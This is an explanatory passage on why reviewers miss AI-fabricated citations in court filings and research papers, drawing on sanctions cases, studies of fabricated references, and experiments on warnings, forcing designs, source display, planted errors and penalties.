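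In the last row, the first reviewer also checks less carefully because she knows somebody will read the brief after her. Together, the two let through almost twice as many errors as one careful person would. Later reviewers may also have less time, like the Delaware local counsel who received his brief at the last minute.

Reviewers who don't trust each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the earlier example of a draft with 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, one reviewer misses about 28. If the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, a second reviewer would reduce that to 8. But because both tend to miss the hard errors, about 12 would remain, more than three quarters of them hard.

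### Four partners and an invented case

In *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), a sanctions order by Judge Thomas Cushing of the Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, the first and last reviewers relied on each other. In January 2025, a jury had returned a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority over lead paint that left two children with brain damage. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a motion that cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a nonexistent case that would have helped the authority on the main dispute about evidence at the trial.

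Danielle Malaty, a partner, used ChatGPT for her part of the research and drafting and did not check the cases it produced. She told Cushing she expected her work to go through several layers of review. She sent her drafts to another partner, Daniel Woods. A third partner, William O'Connell, led the team preparing the motion, and lead counsel Larry Mason signed it.

Mason said he had read the draft for typing errors and for accuracy about the trial. He said nobody expected him to "cite check over 58 cases", and he relied on O'Connell's expertise in appeals. He sent the draft to the client, which returned comments. His assistant then filed the motion using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

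Looking up 58 cases would take about two hours at the speed assumed earlier, but the plaintiffs' lawyer was the one who discovered that *Mack* didn't exist and pointed this out, two months after the filing. Goldberg Segalla apologised and described an "exhaustive investigation" that had traced the citation to one lawyer's use of AI. In July, Mason told Cushing three times that only one case was affected.

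The plaintiffs' lawyer then identified fourteen places where the same motion cited cases for things they did not hold. For example, it cited *Barry v. Owens-Corning* as a case in which the Illinois Supreme Court approved a reduction in damages, but the court had refused to reduce a $12 million award. Cushing concluded that Mason had apparently not read the cases in the 58 days since learning about *Mack*. The investigation had identified who made the mistake but had not led to a proper check of the rest of the motion.

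Cushing ordered the firm to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $49,500 and Mason to pay them $10,000. The total covers the 59.5 hours the plaintiffs' lawyer spent on the problem, at $1,000 an hour. Cushing also struck two sections of the motion. He did not fine Malaty, because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signs.

Mason argued that it was implausible to expect him to read every case his partners had cited, but Cushing held that having a team did not relieve him of responsibility for a brief he had signed. A reasonable inquiry included, at a minimum, reading a favourable and previously undiscovered case on the central dispute. Doing so would have exposed *Mack* as invented, but not necessarily the misrepresented cases, unless that discovery had led Mason to check the other citations.

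Mason also said that he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm banned AI. But the ban had allowed exceptions with approval, and five days before the filing the firm had replaced it with a requirement to review AI output meticulously. A ban on AI can make later reviewers less careful if they assume that everyone follows it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers, who exposed these errors, seem to have made one themselves. Their motion for sanctions included a quotation on candour that ChatGPT had supplied and that does not appear in the cited opinion, according to *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, a blog post by the law firm HeplerBroom.

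### When there is a separate citation review

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, had a separate procedure for reviewing citations, but false ones still reached the court. In the firm's letter of 18 April, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), Andrew Dietderich apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion filed nine days earlier. The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI, and are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policy had not been followed and that the citation review had then missed the errors. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors.

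The citation review had also missed errors apparently made by people. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found mistakes it did not attribute to AI, including a citation that confused a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule. So unusually convincing AI errors don't fully explain why the review failed. Dietderich did not say how many citations the reviewers had compared with their sources, so we can't tell whether they skipped the false ones or looked at them and missed the problem.

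Consulting firms have had the same trouble. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a 2025 report that contained fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) puts the refund at A$98,000. We can't tell from the refund how many people at Deloitte read the report or what they checked. A client can check a report too, but it tends to trust the report because it is paying for reliable work. The lawyers who found the errors in the Illinois and New York filings had no such reason for trust, so they were more independent reviewers than anyone on the side that wrote the filings.

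Repeating a weak check is also less useful than adding a different one. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the judge found that 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. If the AI tools could not look up decisions, none of the three rounds could confirm that the cases were real.

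### Estimating how many false references reach the scientific literature

Even more people may review a scientific article than a brief. Its co-authors read it, moderators may screen it before it appears online as a preprint (a version posted before peer review), and a journal's editors and reviewers assess it before publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many fabricated references get through these checks. It examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

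The team first searched for each reference's title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and the team corrected titles that its software had misread. These two steps reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

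Some real references still had no match, because databases are incomplete and authors make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat every unmatched reference as fabricated. They used the unmatched rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to AI. In simplified form,

fabricated references ≈ (u − u₀) × N

where u is the current unmatched rate, u₀ is the baseline rate and N is the number of references. If the rate rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, for example, they would count 400 fabricated references in every 100,000, without knowing which 400 of the 1,400 unmatched ones they were.

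By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming these trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. This estimate is much less precise than it looks, because it depends on a four-month forecast and a 10% sample of PubMed Central.

The method works only if the baseline would otherwise have stayed the same. If authors began citing more works that databases don't cover, the excess would include real references. But the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, and it then rose more in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (r = 0.441). AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the increase, although a correlation across fields can't show whether AI produced any particular reference.

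Other features of the method probably make the estimate too low. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, and so does an invented title that several other papers have cited. Zhao and colleagues also did not look for misapplied citations, which they think are more common.

### What moderators and journals let through

ArXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues compared papers on the site with 30,981 that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated references was 2.2% in the rejected papers, 4.5 times the rate in the accepted ones. Still, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references were in papers that moderators accepted. Moderators may not have noticed the fabricated references even in the papers they rejected, since such papers often have other faults.

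The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Journals may not have caught all of the other 14.7%, since authors also drop references while revising for other reasons. But the sample included only published papers, so it left out any that editors rejected because of their references.

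The two survival rates come from different sites, with different fields and moderators, and nobody followed the same papers through both stages. Multiplying them therefore doesn't show that 67% of fabricated references get past both.

Fabrication rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

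Papers with more authors had much lower rates of fabricated references than papers by one person or a small team. This could mean that co-authors catch each other's errors, which would be good evidence for adding reviewers. But large teams may also differ in their experience, field and use of AI. Last authors on papers with fabricated references had published much less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, so experience could explain part of the difference.

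### A second count of biomedical papers

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) counted individual fabricated references instead of estimating an excess, and found the same trend but far fewer cases. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose roughly tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

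In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain how the two methods differ. Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references in PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier didn't match its other details and its title was missing from the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

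These figures imply that about one in 12,000 of the verified references was fabricated in 2025, if affected papers averaged as many fabricated references that year as over the whole period. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is equivalent to one in 370, a rate more than 30 times as high. The difference in the months covered can't explain a gap that large.

A more likely explanation is that an invented article has no identifier of its own, so many fabricated references probably carry none. Topaz and colleagues left out references without identifiers, so their count is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues included them, but their excess may also contain real references that have become harder to match. The rise over time is more certain than either total, because each team used the same method throughout.

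Topaz and colleagues also note that fabricated references can come from careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, or paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research for sale. Whatever the cause, papers found to contain them are rarely corrected. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected and that "most people assume someone is checking".

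### What conference reviewers missed

Research on AI appears mainly at conferences, where several reviewers assess each paper within a few weeks. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match, and the researchers checked these by hand. They found a fabricated reference in only 295, so nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms.

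Of those 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last conference, EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers were affected. The true number is probably higher, because the software mainly checked references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv.

Ansari analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The data came from GPTZero, an AI-detection company that had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. If three reviewers had each independently caught 70% of the fabricated references, fewer than 3% would have got past all three. We don't know what share actually got through, because nobody counted the fabricated references in the original submissions.

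Ansari argues that these references got through because each was false in more than one way. Some, for example, had an invented title and a working link to an unrelated paper, which might have reassured a reviewer who clicked it. This is possible, but Ansari examined only the references and had no evidence that any reviewer clicked a link.

One of the references supports a simpler explanation. It listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and said its web address was still "to be updated". Anyone who read the entry attentively would have seen a problem without looking it up. The paper's authors and reviewers evidently either didn't read it or didn't think it was their job to object.

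### Whether reviewers were supposed to check

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a study's methods are sound and its conclusions follow. They may notice that a paper ignores important earlier work, or that it misdescribes a study they know well, but few would expect to look up every reference. Sakai and colleagues think it is nearly impossible for reviewers to spot a single fabricated reference outside their own specialty in the time they have.

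Reviewers' workload supports this. In the review round for ACL 2025, another of the three conferences, reviewers had an average of 3.9 papers each, and the published papers averaged about 43 references. At two minutes per reference, each reviewer would need about five and a half hours to look them all up before assessing the research. Reviewers of the same paper would also repeat each other's lookups.

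Skipping this check mattered less when authors found their own references. They might misdescribe an article or copy its details wrongly, but they had normally come across it somewhere before citing it. With AI, a reference can appear in a paper before anyone has seen the source. Reviewers can still assume that the authors have read it, and nothing in the process tests that assumption.

Some reviewers notice fabricated references. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, mention one who found many while reviewing for a large conference on human–computer interaction. But occasional discoveries aren't a reliable safeguard. Badalova and Mayr report that when the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of papers accepted after peer review, they found references to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. It makes more sense for the authors or the organisers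 to check each reference list once, possibly with software.

### When the database repeats the error

Someone who looks up a reference may still find a false record that seems to confirm it. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so a fabricated reference can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references with such an entry but no identifiable publication has risen steeply since 2024.

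Sakai and colleagues give the example of "Distraction-based attack prompts", which Google Scholar listed as a paper from the ACL 2024 conference. The conference had published no such paper, and the researchers couldn't find one with a similar title anywhere. At least two later papers cited it. Their authors may have copied the reference from Google Scholar without using AI, so a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the person who cited it used a chatbot.

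The database is no longer an independent check if its entry comes from the false reference, because finding that entry only confirms that somebody cited the work before. Citations in several papers may not be stronger evidence, since those papers could all have copied the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues had this problem when they accepted titles that several papers had cited, so their method could miss a larger share of fabricated references as these spread.

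Databases can also make a correct reference look wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors didn't seem to match the records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research. In 229 of them, the largest group, the printed reference was correct and the ACM's stored copy was wrong. A reviewer who relied only on that copy would have blamed the paper's authors for an error they hadn't made.

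Language models may also learn fabricated references from papers and repeat them. Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS references had appeared earlier in the first version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from that version, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it from the preprint. Zhao and colleagues also warn that models may learn false references from published papers, but they did not measure how often this happens.

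Readers can guard against this by finding the work itself. Sakai and colleagues recommend going to the conference's own archive or to arXiv instead of a search engine's entry. A Google Scholar listing with no article behind it doesn't show that a source exists. Lawyers can be misled in a similar way. Castel's opinion in *Mata* discusses *Varghese* at length, so a text search for that name can now turn up a real federal court decision, and only someone who opens it will learn that *Varghese* was invented.

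## Measures meant to make people check: training, prompts and penalties

Any of the four partners in the Chicago case could have found out in a few minutes that *Mack v. Anderson* did not exist. Employers, courts and software designers have tried various ways to get people to check citations. A measure is useful if it leads reviewers to catch more false output without rejecting much more correct output, and if it is worth the time it takes. Researchers don't always report how much correct output reviewers reject, which can make a measure look better than it is.

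### Warnings and training

A warning is easy to give, but it may prompt people to check one kind of output and not another. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for related tasks. Those warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and checking remained uncommon for those tasks.

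Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics before the study, and some said the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a work deadline, made them check less. Checking a calculation may also have been harder than checking a summary, since a reader can check a summary by opening the source but may have to redo a calculation. Checking a citation is more like checking a summary, so a warning might help a lawyer who has never received one.

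Most lawyers have probably heard by now that AI can be wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that regular users of AI already knew this and disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes". They preferred a direct instruction to double-check the answer, and some wanted to know how. But people may ignore an instruction even if they like its wording. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, displaying "Verify" beside each of the machine's instructions made no difference.

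Warnings tailored to the answer may work better than standard ones. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people judged 81% of the most heavily hallucinated answers correctly when they saw a tailored warning, and 69% when they saw a standard one. With milder hallucinations the figures were 89% and 81%. With none they were 100% and 97%, so the tailored warnings didn't make people reject more correct answers. But to tailor a warning, the software has to detect at least roughly what is wrong with the answer, and if it could do that reliably, it could correct the mistake.

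Software can also express doubt in its answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which first-person hedges in AI answers lowered people's trust and made their judgements more accurate.

Training takes longer than a warning and has a mixed record. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had completed a 20-hour course and still did worse with faulty advice. Alimardani's students submitted false material after lessons on verification. In a survey reported in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less improvement in their ability to judge whether it was accurate. One student consulted authoritative sources for data and citations despite little confidence in evaluating the output. Another reminder to check would add little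 for such a student, who would probably benefit more from practice at reading sources.

The timing of these measures may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical research in which measures applied while doctors are making a decision, such as checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

### Prompts at the moment of review

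Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this kind with 72 doctors who had already trained in using AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

Some of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know which doctors had seen the cues then scored the answers.

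Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). If the whole benefit came from the three faulty cases, they scored about 15 points higher on those. The gain there could also have been larger and partly offset by lower scores on the other cases, for example if an unfavourable rating put doctors off a good recommendation.

Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so a gain of 7.6 points would recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

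It is also unclear whether the cues made doctors check more. The traffic light gave them new information about which recommendations were doubtful, and a doctor could have rejected anything marked red without thinking further about the case. That would help the patient when the light was right, but the doctor would be relying on the light instead of checking the recommendation. Researchers could test for this by making some of the lights wrong and seeing whether doctors noticed. They would also have to test the two cues separately, since the benchmark figure may have had no effect.

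### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. Buçinca and colleagues compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

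In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing them, click a button to see them, or wait 30 seconds. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient. The last row is an estimate from the published averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
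| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing measures raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse in those cases than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that accuracy fell by about five points when the AI was right. That drop may be due to chance, but we would also expect it if people became more willing to disagree with the AI.

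Wrong rejections matter more when errors are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 citations are misapplied and forcing has the same effects on a lawyer. She would catch about one more false citation and wrongly reject about five more good ones. Forcing is worthwhile, by the decision rule discussed earlier, if a missed error does more harm than five unnecessary objections. In a court filing it usually would, provided that she rereads a doubtful case instead of deleting it.

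Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who trusted a design more and wanted to use it again tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chose the software version its lawyers preferred could therefore end up with the one that let the most errors through.

The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. But when only the choice of ingredient was counted, both groups improved by similar amounts.

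Later tests have been less consistent. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions did least for people low in need for cognition. Another approach is to show only part of an AI's solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial solutions reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full solutions reduced it more. Withholding information can therefore be counterproductive if people need it to spot the mistake.

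People who decide first may defend their own answer. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. By contrast, Wagner and Holbrook's participants abandoned mostly correct answers when a robot disagreed. Asking people to answer first therefore doesn't guarantee that they will weigh the two answers fairly.

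Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay. But deciding first has a practical advantage in citation checking, because a lawyer can't do it without opening the case. Software could hide the AI's sentence about an opinion until the lawyer had read the opinion and typed a line about what it held. American lawyers already have to read their authorities under *Park v. Kim*, so this would add a minute or two of typing for each case. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

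### Putting the source beside the claim

Designers can make checking easier instead of forcing people to do more work. Irons and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third an explanation by a language model.

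Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, with no significant difference, but these averages don't show what happened. The last two columns below are estimates based on those scores and how often people accepted an answer.

| What people could open | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | about 81% | about 84% |
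| AI explanation | 25 | about 40% | about 98% |

The three paragraphs saved over a quarter of the time and seem to have helped people catch at least as many errors. But people also rejected more correct answers, possibly because three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm them. A lawyer could avoid many of these mistaken rejections if the software also linked to the full opinion, which participants in this group could not see.

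Participants were fastest with the AI explanation and missed most of the errors when using it. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants expected another AI to check whether the answer was correct, so they had some reason to believe what they read. Explanations from a model that hadn't been told to justify the answer might have misled fewer people.

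For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with the AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Similarly, one paragraph can be enough to check a quotation, while a claim about what a court held may depend on several parts of the opinion.

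In the case of the altered passage about *Fletcher*, a paragraph from the opinion about the Parole Commission could show that the case concerned a different law from the one in the brief, but not that the court had later vacated the judgment.

Other experiments support showing people the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested citations that display the steps behind a figure when the reader points at it. It reports two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the second, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate, but the citations came with a fact-checking tool that had already checked the claims against the data. Both effects are desirable, but they did not appear in the same experiment. The paper also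 cites work by Kim and colleagues, in which clickable web sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

Faster checking isn't necessarily accurate. In *HoT* (2025), researchers had a language model highlight the facts in a question that supported each part of its answer. The highlighting cut checking time by almost 25%, to an average of 47 seconds. With it, people recognized 84% of the correct answers as correct but only 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is not much better than guessing.

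Explanations can help experts who have the evidence in front of them. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases, with scans and a short clinical description. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The radiologists could compare each step with the scan, whereas Irons's participants had nothing to compare the explanation with. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped only when they made the answer easier to check.

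### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security services use software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Screeners therefore see weapons on the X-rays more often and learn which ones they missed. Their employers can also use the test images to measure how well they search.

Teachers have tried something similar with AI-written code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers added small bugs to code that a model had generated for students, but the programs still ran. Students described the exercise as practice in reading, tracing and fixing code. The researchers suggest keeping the exercises clear and easy to do, and withdrawing them as students improve. The students' descriptions are encouraging, but we can't tell from them whether the students later caught more bugs that nobody had planted.

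A law firm could plant false citations in drafts. Suppose a lawyer checks 20 briefs a year with 30 citations each, and 1.23% of the citations are fabricated. About seven of the 600 would be fabricated. Planting one more in each brief would raise the total to 27 in 620, or about one in 23 instead of one in 81.

The firm could then estimate how many real errors remain:

real errors in total ≈ r ÷ (k/n)

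where r is the number of real errors she finds, n is the number of planted errors and k is the number of planted errors she finds. If she catches 16 of the 20 planted citations and six real fabrications, the estimate is 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5, so one or two real ones probably remain.

Testing a reviewer with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the firm plants invented case names, it won't learn how well she spots misrepresented holdings. Twenty tests are also too few for a precise figure, since catching 16 is compatible with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

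The lawyer would spend extra time checking the planted false citations, perhaps a few minutes on each. She might also become too suspicious and reject good cases, which the firm could measure by recording her false alarms. The most serious risk is that a planted citation stays in the brief. The software would have to remove every one before filing, because a judge would be unlikely to accept that the firm had invented a case as a training exercise.

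### Making people answer for mistakes

People also check more carefully if they expect to justify their work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants made fewer automation errors when they were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback reduced deference but didn't eliminate it.

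How carefully people check citations probably depends partly on what they have to account for. A firm that asks its lawyers to account for every hour but never asks how they checked a citation gives them a reason to be quick. A partner could instead pick three citations from each brief and ask the junior to show her the supporting passages. She could still miss errors in the other citations, but the junior would have a reason to check them all because they wouldn't know which three she would pick.

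Courts make a lawyer explain herself only if somebody finds a false citation, often months later, so even a large penalty may seem remote when she is finishing a brief. The penalty also came too late to help the client in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*.

In the trademark case, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, despite three rounds of AI review. According to National Law Review (2026), the defence lawyer filed a brief with false citations in June 2025, and Judge Failla ordered him to explain them. His explanation contained another false citation. While she was still considering sanctions, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited one more non-existent case. He admitted that he could have used legal research tools through a bar library.

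In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against the defence lawyer's client, which lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. She found bad faith because the lawyer either knew that his citations were unsound or had deliberately avoided finding out. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the fake citations. That lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because the defence lawyer practised alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the original claim represents up to about 75 hours of work, while looking up all 60 citations would have taken about two hours.

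Making a lawyer pay the opponent may deter false citations more than a fine of the same size paid to the court. The payment gives the opponent a reason to look for errors, which raises the chance that a careless lawyer gets caught. Failla rejected the argument that the opponent's investigation had been unnecessary, saying that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations.

Other American courts have also imposed much harsher penalties than the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several decisions from March 2026. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, another Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 and file the court's order in every case he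 appeared in over the next year.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a court in Oregon dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and ordered their out-of-state lawyers to pay more than $80,000 in fees. It also ordered the local lawyer to pay more than $14,000 for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. Unlike a penalty for the author alone, that sanction gives a second reviewer a reason to check citations.

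Some lawyers keep filing false AI material even after a court has caught them. In April 2026, according to Scientific American, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat his mistake and then, a justice noted, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". At least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for continuing to file false AI material after a warning.

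These lawyers had no excuse for underestimating the risk, so the threat of a penalty alone doesn't make everyone check. But their cases are weak evidence of how well penalties work on average, because lawyers who read about *Mata* and start looking up the cases they cite don't appear in sanctions orders. A court dealing with a repeat offender may do better to require proof of checking, such as a copy of each cited opinion with the relevant passage marked, than to raise the fine again.

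The English High Court looked beyond the individual lawyer in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with another case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It concluded that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior.

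The judges also said that guidance on AI was not enough by itself, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it. They said the court would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so. This puts responsibility on the people who set deadlines and decide who checks what, since a junior who is told to check but has no time to do it can't solve that problem alone.

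### Whether penalties have reduced the number of cases

In May 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that his database had reached a plateau of "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter". It had seemed to be growing exponentially the previous autumn. The change came as courts were imposing heavier penalties, but the timing alone doesn't show that the penalties caused it.

The plateau is hard to see in some of the other figures. UIC Law Library counted 367 American federal cases in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, well over twice the average quarterly rate for 2025. Both accounts could still be right, because most of the 2025 cases probably came late in the year, federal cases are only part of a worldwide database, and Charlotin was describing just two or three months.

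Even a long plateau would not show that lawyers had become more careful. Roughly,

decisions = N × e × q

where N is the number of filings that people draft with AI, e is the share that still contain false material when filed, and q is the chance that somebody notices and a court writes about it. Penalties are supposed to reduce e, but the database shows only the product of all three.

Suppose there were 375 decisions in each of two quarters. If people filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in the first quarter and 200,000 in the second, the rate fell from 3.75 to about 1.9 decisions per 1,000 documents, which is a real improvement. If AI use didn't grow, there was no improvement. Nobody has counted AI-assisted filings, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

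A fall in the rate could also have other causes. Better models would reduce e even if nobody checked more carefully. Judges tired of the subject might deal with false citations in a single sentence, or not mention them, which would reduce q. Opponents who search more actively for errors would raise q and could hide an improvement in checking. Because decisions come some time after filings, the cases in one quarter partly reflect how people worked several months earlier.

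Many of the people in Charlotin's database aren't lawyers, and the threat of professional discipline, such as losing a licence, should affect only lawyers. Researchers could use the database to study deterrence better if they separated the two groups. If cases involving lawyers fell while cases involving self-represented people kept rising, that would be modest evidence of deterrence, though the fall could also be due to lawyers switching to better tools.

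A stronger test would randomly sample filings from courts that had introduced heavier penalties and from similar courts that had not, and check every citation in filings from before and after the change. The result would not depend on q. Cao's claim that sanctions have changed lawyers' behaviour is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the change this way.

### Certification rules

Some judges require lawyers to certify how they used AI or that they checked the result. In 2023, a federal judge in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they had drafted nothing with generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional database. Cao mentions a similar order from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania the same year. The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring a certificate from everyone filing there but decided against it in 2024.

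The main objection is that these rules restate an existing duty. A lawyer who ignored what her signature already certifies under Rule 11 seems unlikely to check her citations because she has to sign a second time.

The objection is right about the law, but a certificate could still affect how lawyers behave. They would have to address citations specifically when they file, and a lawyer who hadn't known that AI could invent cases would learn it from the form. That might have helped Kathleen Wilson, who testified in Mississippi that she didn't know. A certificate would also make a false statement easier to prove. If a lawyer had certified in writing that she opened every case and she plainly had not, a judge would no longer have to decide what counted as a reasonable inquiry.

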